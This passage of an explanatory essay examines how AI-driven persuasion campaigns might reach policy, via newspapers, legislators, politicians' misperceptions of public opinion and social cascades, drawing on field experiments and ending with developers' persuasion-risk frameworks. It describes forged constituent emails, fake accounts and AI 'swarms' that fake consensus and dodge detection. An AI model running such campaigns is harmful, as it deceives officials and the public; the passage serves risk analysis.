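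Suppose a local paper has room for five stories a week about council business, and 50 groups each send it one press release. If the editor picks at random, each group can expect 0.1 stories a week. Now the leaf-blower campaign uses AI to send ten different releases. There are 59 in total, so the campaign can expect

10 × 5 ÷ 59 ≈ 0.85 stories a week,

more than eight times as many as before. But once all 50 groups send ten releases each, everyone is back to 0.1. The advantage comes from using AI more than the competition does, and it lasts only until the others catch up. A real editor wouldn't choose at random and might respond to the flood by reading only releases from people she knows. An unknown group would then be worse off than it was before AI.

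AI-written text is already reaching newspapers. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) used Pangram, the detector that Decker ran on congressional speeches, to find articles written wholly or partly by AI. Pangram flagged 4.5% of opinion pieces in The New York Times, The Washington Post and The Wall Street Journal. Opinion pieces were 6.4 times as likely to be flagged as news articles in the same papers, which implies a rate of about 0.7% for news. The researchers also studied a separate set of reporters, whom they seem to have chosen because they used AI. The share of these reporters' articles that used AI rose from almost nothing before 2023 to more than 40% in 2025.

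Many of the flagged opinion pieces were by senators, governors, chief executives and Nobel prize winners. These people could publish in national newspapers long before chatbots existed, so the figures don't show that AI has helped outsiders get published. Prominent people, or their staff, may just be spending less time writing.

The same study found that 41% of the articles Pangram classed as fully AI-generated contained hallucinations, or false information the AI made up. This is more concerning given the German experiment, in which one false headline changed what many readers believed about crime.

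A campaign that can't get into an established newspaper could use AI to start its own news site. *Influence of unknown media on public opinion* found that unfamiliar outlets influence their readers about as much as mainstream ones do. The main obstacle is that people avoid unfamiliar outlets. AI can fill the site with articles, but that doesn't bring in readers.

Stories can also spread from one outlet to another. *Media Slant is Contagious* (Widmer, Galletta and Ash, 2020) uses cable channel numbers to estimate how Fox News affected local newspapers between 2005 and 2008. It estimates that raising Fox News viewership by one standard deviation, relative to CNN and MSNBC, would make local papers' language 0.31 standard deviations more like that of Fox. The effect appeared even in their local stories, which they couldn't have copied from a national channel. But Fox already had a large audience,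 and its influence on the papers seems to have depended on how many of their readers watched it. A new website with a few hundred visitors would be much less likely to influence other outlets in this way.

None of these studies shows that AI-generated content changed the political agenda. The newspaper study comes closest, but it measured how much AI text newspapers published, not whether that text changed their coverage or what politicians talked about. Researchers could test this directly with King and colleagues' method, by having outlets publish openly labelled AI-written articles in randomly chosen weeks and counting the posts, speeches and bills that follow.

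Counting posts would be less reliable today than in 2014, because a language model can run thousands of accounts that all write differently. King and colleagues counted separate authors partly to check that bots weren't producing the increase, but this check works less well when one operator can pose as many authors. Politicians face the same difficulty. Barberá and colleagues note that some track public concerns with dashboards of social media discussion. A campaign could make an issue rise on those dashboards without getting any real people to talk about it.

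## What happens when politicians take up a message?

Winning over one legislator can do more for a policy than winning over thousands of voters, because the legislator votes on it and other people copy the legislator's position. In field experiments, none of which used AI, letters from state legislators persuaded about 5% of the constituents who didn't already agree with them, and briefing one legislator on a bill seems to have raised support for it among colleagues in the same office.

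### Do voters follow their representatives?

Voters often agree with the politicians they support, but this could be because they chose politicians who already agreed with them. In *The Causal Effects of Elite Position-Taking on Voter Attitudes*, Broockman and Butler (2017) tested whether voters also adopt their politicians' views by recruiting eight Democratic state legislators in one Midwestern state to share their views with randomly chosen constituents.

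In the first experiment, the researchers surveyed 1,210 voters in one legislator's district on four issues where they expected his position to be unpopular, and dropped the 64 who agreed with him on all four. A random half of the rest got a letter on official paper giving his position on one or two issues where they didn't share it. A week later, in a phone survey presented as unrelated to the letters, those voters were 6.5 percentage points more likely to agree with him than voters who got no letter (95% interval 0.6 to 12.4).

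The other seven legislators took part in a second experiment on 17 issues, including the minimum wage, marijuana and school vouchers. This time everyone got a letter. Some letters only introduced the legislator, some also stated a position with almost no justification, and some argued for the position at length.

| Letter, compared with one that took no position | Change in agreement | Change in disagreement |
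|---|---|---|
| Position with almost no justification | +4.5 points (−0.6 to 9.6) | −7.1 points (−12.4 to −1.8) |
| Position with extensive arguments | +3.2 points (−1.9 to 8.3) | −3.5 points (−9.0 to 2.0) |

Only the 7.1-point fall in disagreement is clearly distinguishable from zero, and some of the voters who stopped disagreeing became undecided instead of agreeing. The longer arguments didn't detectably help, perhaps because many people didn't read them. Using AI to write better arguments for a legislator's letters might therefore help very little. In conversations, though, AI's main advantage seems to be its ability to produce a lot of argument.

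Constituents who learned that their representative disagreed with them seemed to rate the representative about as highly as before. Broockman and Butler could rule out a fall in approval of more than about 3% of the scale.

Few people knew the politicians who sent the letters. Only 20% of the control group in the second experiment had heard of their legislator, so a better-known politician might have more influence. But no opponent sent a competing letter, and the researchers measured opinions only once, a week later. They also reached fewer than half of the original respondents for the second survey.

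Researchers could test the influence of a much more prominent politician, Donald Trump, because he had taken both liberal and conservative positions on the same issues. Barber and Pope (2018), in *Does Party Trump Ideology?*, showed some Republicans a liberal statement by Trump and others a conservative one. Each group moved in the direction of the statement it saw, as Pope explained in UtahPolicy's *Donald Trump is a legendary flip-flopper*. Strong Republicans and people who knew little about politics were among the most likely to follow him. If Republicans had agreed with Trump only because they were conservative, his liberal statements would not have moved them to the left.

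Arguments can still persuade people whose party leader opposes them. Tappin, Berinsky and Rand (2023) tested 48 messages on 24 policy issues for their study *Partisans’ receptivity to persuasive messaging is undiminished by countervailing party leader cues*. They told some participants that their own party's leader, Trump or Joe Biden, took the opposite side. The messages persuaded those participants about as well as everyone else. Brailey and Kelly (2024) reanalysed the data in *A Robustness Reproduction of Tappin, Berinsky and Rand (2023)* and confirmed the result.

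In *Have we become too partisan to be swayed?*, Rand explains that people seemed to treat the leader's position and the argument as separate pieces of evidence. If an AI campaign for a leaf-blower ban raises support among the mayor's followers by five points, and the mayor's opposition lowers it by seven, support ends two points below where it started. A before-and-after poll would make the campaign look as if it had reduced support, even though support would have fallen by seven points without it.

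The leaders' positions in that experiment came without supporting arguments, but a real party leader has friendly media to supply them. NOMIS Foundation's *Policy over party* (2026) describes a study in which people relied less on their party's position when they had clear information about a policy. Encouraging them to think harder about politics made no measurable difference.

### Legislators who copy their colleagues

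Legislators can't study every bill, so they often rely on colleagues they trust. This influence is hard to measure because colleagues who trust each other tend to agree anyway. Zelizer (2019), in *When one state legislator changes their position, expect others to follow*, avoided this problem with an experiment in a state legislature where most members shared an office suite with one or two others. Legislative staff prepared reports on bills about veterans, and the legislators who received each report were chosen at random. Some legislators therefore had no report on a bill although an officemate did, so any extra support they gave that bill must have come through someone else.

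Zelizer estimates that the effect on officemates was 80% as large as the effect on the legislators who got the reports. If a campaign briefs one legislator in each of 40 two-person offices, and each briefing raises that legislator's chance of support by five percentage points, the campaign gains two supporters on average among the legislators it briefs (40 × 0.05). It gains another 1.6 among their officemates (40 × 0.04), for a total of 3.6.

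Staff delivered the reports between weeks five and eight of a roughly 14-week session. Support began to rise among recipients in week eight or nine, but among their officemates only around week ten or twelve. The officemates seem to have copied their colleagues after seeing what they did, so a campaign that persuades someone a few days before a vote may get only that person's vote. The journal version, *Is Position-Taking Contagious?* (2019), also reports that colleagues' cues generally added to the influence of other expert information rather than replacing it.

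The 80% figure is less certain than it sounds. Zelizer's *Supplementary Materials for “Is Position-Taking Contagious?”* (2018) gives separate results for the second of two experiments. In that experiment, either a staffer or an outside advocate briefed legislators. These estimates adjust for differences between bills and between legislators.

| Who gave the briefing | Effect on the legislator briefed | Effect on officemates |
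|---|---|---|
| Legislative staffer | 4.4 points (−2.9 to 11.7) | 6.4 points (0.5 to 12.3) |
| Outside advocate | 0.7 points (−6.4 to 7.8) | 4.4 points (−1.5 to 10.3) |

It's hard to see how a briefing could persuade the legislator in the next room but not the one who heard it. The legislator who heard it may have passed on the information without acting on it, but chance is a simpler explanation. If chance can produce the four points for the legislator in the next room, it may also account for much of the staffer's six points.

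The bills were also popular with both parties, and Zelizer measured cosponsorship, which is easier to give than a vote on a divisive bill. Some evidence suggests that legislators influence each other's votes too. A podcast by the Niskanen Center, an American think tank, describes research by Fong on legislators who joined a new committee in the middle of a term. Colleagues who usually cosponsored bills with them began voting with them more often on that committee's subjects. The best person for a campaign to persuade may therefore be the one others regard as the expert, although an expert who already knows the arguments is presumably harder to persuade.

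### One per cent of voters or one legislator?

Suppose a state legislator represents 60,000 voters, and half of them favour a leaf-blower ban. One campaign persuades 1% of all the voters, or 600 people. Another persuades the legislator, who then writes to the 30,000 voters who don't favour the ban. If her letter works as well as the briefly justified ones in Broockman and Butler's second experiment, the number who come to agree is

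30,000 × 0.045 = 1,350.

That is more than twice as many as the first campaign persuaded. The 4.5-point estimate is an intent-to-treat effect, so it already accounts for unopened letters. But its 95% interval runs from a loss of about 180 supporters to a gain of about 2,900. The legislator also has to write to at least 44% of the voters who don't favour the ban to persuade as many as the first campaign did.

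The legislator's own vote matters more than her letters. Imagine a chamber of 100 members in which a bill needs 51 votes, and suppose the number of other members in favour is equally likely to be anything from 40 to 60. Her vote decides the outcome only if exactly 50 others are in favour, which has a chance of 1 in 21. Persuading her therefore raises the bill's chance of passing by about 4.8 percentage points. If she also brings 0.8 of a colleague with her, as Zelizer's estimate would suggest, the gain is

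1.8 ÷ 21 ≈ 8.6 percentage points.

The first campaign, which persuades 1% of her voters, helps the bill only by making her more likely to support it. In Gilens and Page's data, a one-point increase in public support was associated with a 0.46-point increase in the chance that a policy was adopted. If the same figure applied to her vote, the campaign would raise the bill's chance of passing by about 0.02 points (0.0046 × the 4.8 points her vote adds), not counting any influence on colleagues. Under the same assumption, persuading 1% of voters in all 100 districts, or 60,000 people, would gain the bill less than half a vote on average.

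| Input | Value | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Voters in the district, and the share who favour the ban | 60,000 and 50% | Assumed |
| Voters persuaded by the first campaign | 1% | Assumed |
| Voters who get the legislator's letter | Everyone who doesn't favour the ban | Assumed, and generous |
| Effect of the letter | 4.5 points | Measured, but not distinguishable from zero |
| Colleagues gained for each legislator persuaded | 0.8 | Measured for cosponsorship of veterans' bills |
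| Effect of one point of district support on the legislator's vote | 0.46 points | Measured for federal policies, and only assumed to apply here |
| Other members in favour | Any number from 40 to 60 | Assumed |

The comparison assumes that the second campaign persuades the legislator. On these figures, it needs only about a 0.5% chance of success to match the first campaign's effect on the bill. If legislators were ten times as responsive to their districts, the second campaign would need about a 5% chance. Nobody seems to have measured how often an AI can change a legislator's mind, and the chance of persuading one with firm views or party orders might be below either threshold.

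### What politicians think the public wants

A campaign can also win a legislator's vote by changing what she believes her constituents want. Politicians are often badly wrong about this. Broockman and Skovron (2018), in *Bias in Perceptions of Public Opinion among Political Elites*, surveyed American state legislators and candidates in 2012 and 2014, and collected 3,765 responses. They asked what percentage of people in the politician's district would agree with various policies, then compared the answers with a large survey of the public. These are the averages for some of the policies in the 2014 survey:

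| Policy | Actual support | Politicians' estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Background checks for all gun sales | 84.3% | 48.5% |
| Banning assault rifles | 57.5% | 39.0% |
| Same-sex marriage | 56.6% | 49.6% |
| Always allowing abortion | 55.3% | 46.0% |
| Letting police question anyone they suspect of being in the country illegally | 38.2% | 50.1% |

In every row, politicians' average estimate gets the majority position wrong and makes the public look more conservative than it was. Both parties made these errors, but Republicans' were larger. Politicians still had some idea of how their districts differed, since they gave higher estimates where support was higher.

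Politicians elsewhere make similar mistakes. Pilet, Sheffer and colleagues (2023), in *Do Politicians Outside the United States Also Think Voters Are More Conservative*, interviewed 866 politicians in Belgium, Canada, Germany and Switzerland, and found that 81% of those they could assess overestimated how conservative the public was. Immigration was an exception, since Canadian and German politicians thought the public was more *liberal* on it than it was. The same research project found that politicians were no better than ordinary voters at estimating public support, according to University of Antwerp's *How accurate are politicians’ estimations of public opinion?*

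The format of the survey question may explain part of politicians' error in judging residents' views. In an experiment with nearly 800 Canadian municipal politicians, they overestimated residents' conservatism half as much when they drew the whole spread of residents' views as when they gave a single average.

Whether forged messages could exploit these errors depends on what causes them. Broockman and Skovron suspect that politicians misjudge opinion because they hear from an unrepresentative part of the public. In a 2008 survey, Republicans were 39% more likely than Democrats to report contacting their member of the House of Representatives. In 2009 a memo from a group linked to the Tea Party, a conservative protest movement, advised activists to pack politicians' public meetings so that the politicians would feel a majority opposed Barack Obama's agenda. That tactic used real people, but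 someone could use AI to write emails with the same aim.

Pilet and colleagues found less support for this explanation. In the four countries they studied, conservatives weren't consistently more likely than liberals to contact politicians, except about pensions. That weakens the case that messages cause the error, and so the case that fake messages could easily make it worse.

Politicians may also assume that voters share their own opinions. Pereira's *Understanding and Reducing Biases in Elite Beliefs About the Electorate* found evidence of both this assumption and unequal contact with different groups of voters in surveys of Swedish members of parliament. The Niskanen Center's *Elites misperceive the public* describes a strong tendency among American elites to believe that the public agrees with them, but less sign that they generally overestimate how conservative the public is.

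Forged support can lead a politician to vote the way most residents want if she has misjudged their views. Suppose 55% of residents want a leaf-blower ban, but a councillor who follows the majority thinks only 46% do. A forged campaign for the ban might raise her estimate to 51%, and she would then vote for it. She would more easily believe a forged campaign against the ban, because it fits what she already thinks, but it wouldn't change her vote.

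Experiments that tried to correct politicians' beliefs about public opinion have had mixed results. When Butler and Nickerson sent New Mexico's legislators polls of their districts, the legislators' votes moved closer to district opinion. But in *Correcting Bias in Perceptions of Public Opinion Among American Elected Officials* (2020), Kalla and Porter offered more than 2,300 legislators an online dashboard of their constituents' opinions, and only 11% looked at it. Those who did were no more accurate afterwards. The New Mexico polls may have had more effect because they gave legislators a short result about a spending decision they were about to make.

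Attempts to correct how politicians think about voters have had mixed results. In one experiment, Swiss officials who were encouraged not to assume that voters agreed with them made that assumption less, but they became no better at identifying which side had the majority. The Niskanen Center interview also covers research by Thal, in which correcting politicians' mistakes about their constituents' finances didn't change the politicians' opinions. However, *Correcting misperceptions of out-partisans decreases American legislators' support for undemocratic practices* (2023) reports a survey experiment with 534 state legislators in which accurate information about the other party's voters changed what the legislators said they supported.

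All these researchers supplied accurate information. Someone who forges information can choose whatever figure suits the campaign, but a legislator who ignores a free, accurate dashboard may also ignore flattering forged information.

### When politicians repeat AI-generated material

In August 2024 Donald Trump posted images, some of them AI-generated, suggesting that the singer Taylor Swift and her fans supported him for president. Swift endorsed Kamala Harris the next month and said the false images had convinced her to be open about how she would vote. The images therefore seem to have helped produce a real elite cue for Harris, though Swift had backed the Democratic candidate in 2020 and might have endorsed Harris anyway.

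After Hurricane Helene that autumn, an AI-generated picture of a crying girl in a boat with a puppy spread among critics of the government's response. Amy Kremer, a member of the Republican National Committee, shared it. When people told her it might be fake, she left it up and said it represented what real victims were going through.

The case closest to policy comes from Alaska, where the state's education commissioner used AI in 2024 to help draft a proposal on restricting phones in schools. The draft cited academic studies that don't exist. The commissioner sent the state board of education corrected references before it voted to adopt the proposal, but some false ones remained in the document that the department later released.

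In all three cases, AI gave politicians material for positions they already held, so none should be counted as AI persuading a politician. Trump already wanted Swift's support, Kremer already believed the government was failing the victims, and Alaska's commissioner was already writing a policy on phones. Three well-known cases can't show how often politicians use AI material this way, and people notice a fake picture more easily than a sound argument that a politician borrowed from a chatbot. But the cases fit the objection that politicians take up whatever already suits them, which would make a message's appearance in a speech weak evidence of its influence.

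The experiments on legislators only partly address this objection. Legislators were randomly assigned to receive Zelizer's reports, so the extra support can't have come only from those who would have backed the bills anyway. But nearly everyone likes to help veterans, and the reports may have given legislators a reason to support bills they hadn't looked at. The experiments don't show that a briefing can get a legislator to abandon a position.

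If ten legislators repeat a campaign's argument and eight of them would have voted the same way regardless, the campaign has gained two votes.

The other eight may still have been useful to it. The legislators in Broockman and Butler's experiments already held the positions in their letters. The researchers changed only which constituents heard about those positions, and hearing about them persuaded some constituents. An AI campaign that gets a sympathetic politician to speak up could also persuade constituents, even though it would gain no extra vote in the legislature.

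## Can small effects on individuals grow into large ones?

Small effects can grow if each person who acts prompts others to act, and experiments confirm that this happens. The growth is usually modest but varies enormously between settings. On the crowdfunding site Kickstarter, one planted donation brought in more than one further donation on average. On the petition site Change.org, it took about 150 planted signatures to bring in one more.

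Most studies of AI persuasion leave out this growth because they measure people one at a time. If the 20 emails in the leaf-blower example prompt neighbours to write too, the average effect on individuals understates the increase in emails to the council. The average effect could be the same in two cities whose councils receive very different numbers of emails.

### One person in a crowd of 100

In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, Granovetter (1978) imagined 100 people milling around a square where a riot might start. Each person has a threshold, the number of others who must be rioting before they join in. One person has a threshold of 0 and will riot alone, another has a threshold of 1, and so on up to 99. The first person breaks a window, which brings in the second, those two bring in the third, and eventually all 100 are rioting.

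If someone whose threshold is 2 replaces the person whose threshold is 1, the average threshold rises by only 0.01. But the first person now breaks a window and nobody follows, so there is one rioter.

One convincing fake rioter could restart that riot. If the second crowd believed that two people were rioting, both people with a threshold of 2 would join, and everyone else would follow. Fake participants might therefore matter even if they persuade nobody, as long as they fill a gap in the thresholds like this one.

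Granovetter's model also works for large populations. If r is the share of people acting now, the share who will act next is F(r), the share whose threshold is r or lower. The process stops when F(r) equals r. Suppose thresholds in a city follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 12 percentage points, and a campaign lowers everyone's threshold by one point.

| Average threshold | Share of people who end up acting |
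|---|---|
| 27% | 1.8% |
| 26% | 2.5% |
| 25% | 4.0% |
| 24% | Almost 100% |

The campaign has the same effect on every individual at each step, but it gets an extra 0.7% of people to act in a city that starts at 27% and an extra 96% in a city that starts at 25%. A researcher who tested it only in the first city would not learn that it could have such a large effect in the second.

Real crowds are probably less sensitive to small changes than this. Macy and Evtushenko (2020), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, simulated crowds of 100 close to the tipping point. When people followed their thresholds exactly, nearly everyone ended up taking part in about a quarter of the crowds, and the rest stalled. When people sometimes acted a little too early or too late, nearly everyone took part in every crowd, because someone always acted early enough to keep participation growing. Groups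 of ten remained hard to predict. A committee of ten legislators may therefore be easier to tip with a lucky push than a city, but these are simulations, and nobody has measured legislators' thresholds.

### Adding up the chain

A simpler model ignores thresholds and counts how many further actions each action prompts on average. Call this number R. If a campaign starts with S actions, they prompt S × R more, those prompt S × R² more, and so on. When R is below 1, the total is

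S + SR + SR² + … = S ÷ (1 − R).

If R is 0.5, the campaign's 20 emails grow to 40. If R is 0.9, they grow to 200, and if R is 0.95, they grow to 400. A small error in R therefore changes the total much more when R is close to 1 than when it is low.

When R is 1, the formula breaks down because each round is on average as big as the one before. Above 1, the rounds tend to grow, but a chain can still die out by chance. If R is 1.1 and the number of people who follow each email varies randomly (in a Poisson distribution), a chain that starts from one email has an 82% chance of dying out. With 20 starting emails, the chance that all the chains die out falls to about 2%. Even a chain that survives eventually stops growing, because people who have already written don't write again. In the standard version of this model, which epidemiologists use for diseases, an R of 1.1 would lead about 18% of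 the people who could join to do so.

### What happens after a false start

To measure R, researchers need to create the first action themselves, because a petition may already have many signatures because it is a good petition. Arnout van de Rijt and three colleagues did this on four websites in a 2014 study, which Healy (2014) quotes at length in *success breeds success up to a point*. On one of the sites, Kickstarter, they donated to 100 of 200 unfunded projects, chosen at random. Of the projects they donated to, 70% attracted other donors, compared with 39% of the rest. Those projects received an average of 2.49 later donations, compared with 1.11 for the rest.

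In an experiment on Change.org, researchers added 12 signatures to 100 of 200 new petitions. Afterwards, 66% of those petitions gained at least one more signature, compared with 52% of the others, according to the State University of New York. They gained an average of 2.32 further signatures, compared with 1.74 for the others, but this difference was not statistically significant.

*Success-Breeds-Success in Collective Political Behavior* (van de Rijt, Akin and colleagues, 2016) repeated the petition test with 400 petitions created for the study, all asking American states to tax the rich more. Each began with 5, 23, 41 or 59 signatures from students and staff who supported the cause. The petitions that started with 5 gained an average of 0.47 signatures from outsiders, and those that started with 59 gained 0.81. These averages exclude people who signed more than one petition, one of whom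 signed 321. With repeat signers included, the effect wasn't distinguishable from zero.

If R stays the same throughout a chain, these results imply the following values.

| What the researchers planted | Further actions for each planted one | Implied R |
|---|---|---|
| One Kickstarter donation | 1.38 | 0.58 |
| 12 Change.org signatures, 2014 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 5 to 59 Change.org signatures, 2016 | 0.006 | 0.006 |

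The petition figures are the closest to politics, and they are tiny. They probably understate R in a real campaign, because they measure only the effect of seeing a higher number on the page. The planted signers didn't send the petition to their friends, and none of the petitions got enough signatures to appear on the site's list of popular ones. Van de Rijt and colleagues expect friends' signatures to have more influence than strangers'.

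The Kickstarter figure may overstate what a larger push would achieve. In a second test there, 32% of projects with no planted donor attracted a later donation, compared with 74% of those with one planted donor and 87% of those with four. Most of the gain came from the first donor, and the difference between one and four wasn't statistically significant. These percentages can't exceed 100, so they might miss some growth in the number of donations, but they suggest that R falls as a chain grows.

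A single vote can also have a lasting effect on a comment's rating. In *Social influence bias*, Muchnik, Aral and Taylor (2013) ran an experiment on 101,281 comments on a news-sharing website, giving some a fake upvote and others a fake downvote. A fake upvote made the next viewer 32% more likely to upvote the comment and raised its final rating by 25% on average, according to MIT News' *how online ratings affect your judgment*. This effect appeared in comments on politics, but not in those on economics or general news. Fake downvotes had no lasting effect because other users corrected them.

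*Science paper on Social Influence Bias* (Taylor, 2013) reports little evidence that the fake upvotes worked by attracting readers who like to upvote. The same groups of users gave a higher share of upvotes, so at least part of the effect was a change of opinion. But an opinion about a stranger's comment is much easier to change than one about abortion or taxes.

### Does a false majority last?

A misleading early lead in popularity matters more for policy if it lasts until somebody makes a decision. In *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) let 14,341 people listen to 48 unknown songs and download the ones they liked. Some participants saw only the songs. The rest were in one of eight separate "worlds", where they also saw how often earlier visitors to that world had downloaded each song. Hits were bigger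 in these worlds than among participants who saw only the songs, and they differed from world to world. Quality still limited how far a song could rise or fall, since the best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well.

In *Leading the Herd Astray*, a follow-up with 12,207 people, Salganik and Watts (2008) inverted the songs' popularity ranking. Most songs then kept some of their false popularity or unpopularity. However, van de Rijt (2019) reanalysed the music experiments in *Self-Correcting Dynamics in Social Influence Processes* and found that the better songs were recovering and seemed to be still recovering when the experiments ended. He then ran a longer experiment, in which the better option won every time.

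His explanation is that an option keeps a false lead only if it attracts at least as large a share of newcomers as it already has. Suppose 15% of people would naturally choose option A, but 95% of early choosers happen to pick it. If newcomers settle halfway between their own taste and the crowd's, 55% of them choose A. Once there have been as many newcomers as early choosers, A's overall share has fallen to 75%. The next newcomers see a smaller majority, so they choose A less often.

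*The marginal majority effect* (2024) reports that a false lead can last when the pull of being slightly ahead is stronger than the difference in quality between the options. Suppose that appearing to have a majority adds six points to a policy's support. If 48% of people naturally favour the policy, a fake majority would raise support to 54% and become real. If only 40% favour it, support would rise to 46%, and people would soon see that it lacked a majority. A faked consensus is therefore most dangerous on close questions, where a small shift is also most likely to change the result of a vote.

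Self-correction also requires that people can see both options. Van de Rijt limits his argument to settings where unpopular choices stay visible, and a policy that the news media ignore may not stay visible.

People can also turn against an established majority. Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018), in *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention*, paid 194 people in ten online groups to agree with a partner on a name for a face. Once each group had settled on a name, the researchers added people who insisted on a different one. In the five groups where these newcomers made up less than 25% of members, only 6% of the others were using the new name at the end. In the five groups where they made up 25% to 31%, most of the others switched. Two of the groups differed by only one newcomer, and the new name caught on only in the group with the extra one.

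In a city of 100,000, a quarter would be 25,000 committed residents, and the leaf-blower campaign persuaded only 1,000. A quarter is much easier to reach in an online forum, where 67 fake accounts would be enough if there were 200 real members. But Centola and colleagues warn that 25% isn't a universal figure. Their participants also lost money whenever they failed to match their partner, a penalty that residents don't face when they disagree with their neighbours about leaf blowers.

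### From alarm to regulation

In 1999 the economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein applied the idea of cascades to law. People judge a danger partly by how easily they can think of an example, so each news story makes the danger seem more likely and produces more talk about it. People who doubt the danger keep quiet because they don't want to look callous or ignorant. Officials then hear only from people who are alarmed, so they regulate. Kuran and Sunstein called this an *availability cascade* and argued that activists and companies deliberately start them.

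One of their cases was Alar, a chemical that growers sprayed on apples to keep them on the tree. On 26 February 1989 the television programme *60 Minutes* broadcast an environmental group's warning that Alar could give children cancer. Parents and schools stopped buying apples. The manufacturer stopped selling Alar for use on food in June, and the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) ended that use later in the year.

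The EPA had already been worried for years, although the timing makes it look as if a cascade changed policy. It proposed a ban in 1985 but dropped the idea after its scientific advisers criticised the evidence. On 1 February 1989, more than three weeks before the broadcast, it announced that it would start moving towards a ban because of troubling results from new animal tests. The journalist Elliott Negin argued in the *Columbia Journalism Review* in 1996 that the danger was real and that the press was wrong to remember the episode as a baseless scare.

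The broadcast probably sped up a decision the agency was already heading towards. That is still a policy effect, and possibly a large one for the growers, but it is much smaller than causing a regulation that would not otherwise have existed. Whether Alar was dangerous is a separate question, because people can spread a true warning in the same way as a false one. The case also began with one of the most-watched programmes on American television, which few AI campaigns could count on.

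Kuran and Sunstein picked alarms that led to action, so their cases can't show how often cascades happen. A researcher estimating that would also need to count the forgotten alarms that didn't lead to action.

### Crowds that don't exist

AI could create the false start and then keep adding to it. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025) describes a "swarm" of AI-controlled accounts that remember past conversations, pursue a shared goal and adapt to the replies they get. Thousands of these accounts could join different communities and express the same view in each community's own style. Real members would think that many independent people held the view, and some would adopt it. Schroeder and colleagues call this false appearance of agreement *synthetic consensus*.

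Some of their argument rests on things that have already happened. Language models have changed people's beliefs in experiments, and fake videos and fabricated news outlets appeared in 2024 election campaigns. A pro-Russian network called Pravda copies articles across hundreds of websites with few human readers, apparently so that AI companies' web crawlers will collect them as training data.

The synthetic consensus is a forecast. Schroeder and colleagues say that their proposed routes to harm depend partly on how platforms rank and moderate posts. To support the idea that swarms could tip social norms, they cite the naming experiment, in which the norm changed only when at least a quarter of the group held out against it. They also write that people rely more on what their peers think than on evidence, but the petition experiments suggest that strangers' opinions can have very little influence.

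The main historical example from Schroeder and colleagues also gives reason for doubt. Russia's Internet Research Agency ran a large operation on Twitter in 2016, but 1% of users saw 70% of its content, and researchers detected no effect on opinions or turnout. Schroeder and colleagues reply that people ran that operation, and that AI would remove the limits on its cost and speed. Cheaper posts don't automatically reach more people, though AI might also be better at getting into the right communities.

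Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues (2026) report in *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* that, as of October 2026, there was no clear evidence that fully autonomous swarms were running influence operations at scale. They expect people working with AI to run such operations first, with people supplying local knowledge and the AI supplying volume and translation. Their paper concerns Africa, where only about 36% of people used the internet in 2025. That limits a swarm's direct reach, but the people online include many of the journalists, politicians and civil servants who set the national agenda.

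A swarm might affect policy without any cascade, because it may change perceived public opinion far more than it changes the public's views. If the 2016 petition result held at a much larger scale, 10,000 fake signatures would attract only about 60 real ones. But an official who believed the fake signatures were real would see more than 10,000 supporters.

### What stops a cascade

Most cascades end on their own. A 2012 study by Sharad Goel, Duncan Watts and Daniel Goldstein of how content and products spread in seven online settings found that the vast majority of cascades were small and ended within one step of the person who started them. The petitions in the 2014 experiment had almost stopped gaining signatures after two weeks.

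Opponents also respond. If 200 emails for the leaf-blower ban prompt landscapers to send 150 against it, the campaign's lead is only 50. A campaign can also cause a backlash if it is exposed. In California, reports of faked emails helped to pass a law against AI impersonation.

Platforms can remove fake accounts, which reduces the number of initial messages in the branching model, and audiences can learn to ignore fake messages, which reduces R. With 20 fake emails and an R of 0.9, removing half of the emails before anybody sees them cuts the total from 200 to 100. If all 20 get through but readers have become more sceptical, so that R falls to 0.6, the total falls to 50.

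Platforms may not try very hard to stop fake accounts. Schroeder and colleagues point out that these accounts inflate the activity figures that bring in advertising money, although a platform would lose out if so many appeared that real users left. Detection also relies largely on finding accounts that behave too much alike, and the accounts in a swarm could behave differently from one another.

### A wider range of outcomes

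The possibility of a cascade should make a forecast much less certain, even where it changes the average only moderately. Suppose the leaf-blower campaign's 20 emails normally grow to about 40, but there is a 1% chance that they set off a cascade of 2,000. The average rises to

0.99 × 40 + 0.01 × 2,000 ≈ 60 emails,

which is half as many again. The standard deviation rises from about 9 emails to about 195, more than twenty times as much. The most likely result is still around 40.

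If opponents are just as likely to set off a cascade of 2,000 emails against the ban, the campaign's average lead goes back to about 40, and the uncertainty increases further. The average effect on *policy* may also change less than the number of emails does, because a council might treat 2,000 emails much as it would treat 200. In the Michigan experiment, extra calls seemed to make no difference.

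Uncertainty about R raises the average total, because the formula curves upwards. If R is equally likely to be 0.5 or 0.9, the 20 emails grow to either 40 or 200, an average of 120. Putting the average R of 0.7 into the formula gives only 67. A forecaster should therefore work out the total for each plausible R and then average the totals.

Rare cascades are also easy to miss. If each campaign has a 1% chance of setting one off, a study of 50 campaigns has a 60% chance of including none, and its estimate of the average effect would then look misleadingly small and precise.

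Records of who prompted whom would be the most direct evidence of a cascade. If each email to the council came through a personal link, researchers could see that 20 people brought in 18 others, who brought in 16 more, and estimate that each person recruited about 0.9 others (R ≈ 0.9). A rising count of emails isn't enough, because hundreds of residents might write separately after the same noisy Saturday morning. The records would also have to distinguish real people from fake accounts, because an operator could produce any value of R by having fake accounts reply to one another.

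Where no such records exist, researchers could give initial pushes of different sizes to many separate communities, like the eight worlds in the music experiments, and keep observing them after the pushes stop. They should compare the spread of the results as well as the average, because the average alone would hide a case where most treated communities look like the untreated ones but the effect has grown very large in two or three.

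## What should an evaluation of AI persuasion risk measure?

An evaluation of AI persuasion risk should measure how officials respond to AI campaigns, as well as how much a chatbot changes what its users believe and do. Officials' response is the most uncertain step, but no major developer appears to have published a test that measures it. Developers' tests measure only the effect on individual users.

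### Who tests for persuasion?

Leading AI developers publish frameworks that list the dangerous abilities they check for before releasing a model. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) leaves out persuasion, while Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* includes it under the name "harmful manipulation". The European Union's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI (2025) also covers harmful manipulation.

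| | Is persuasion covered? | Threshold | Outcomes beyond individual beliefs and behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Not since April 2025 | None | None |
| Google DeepMind | Yes, as a form of misuse | Large, systematic changes in beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings | Severe harm, but no policy outcome |
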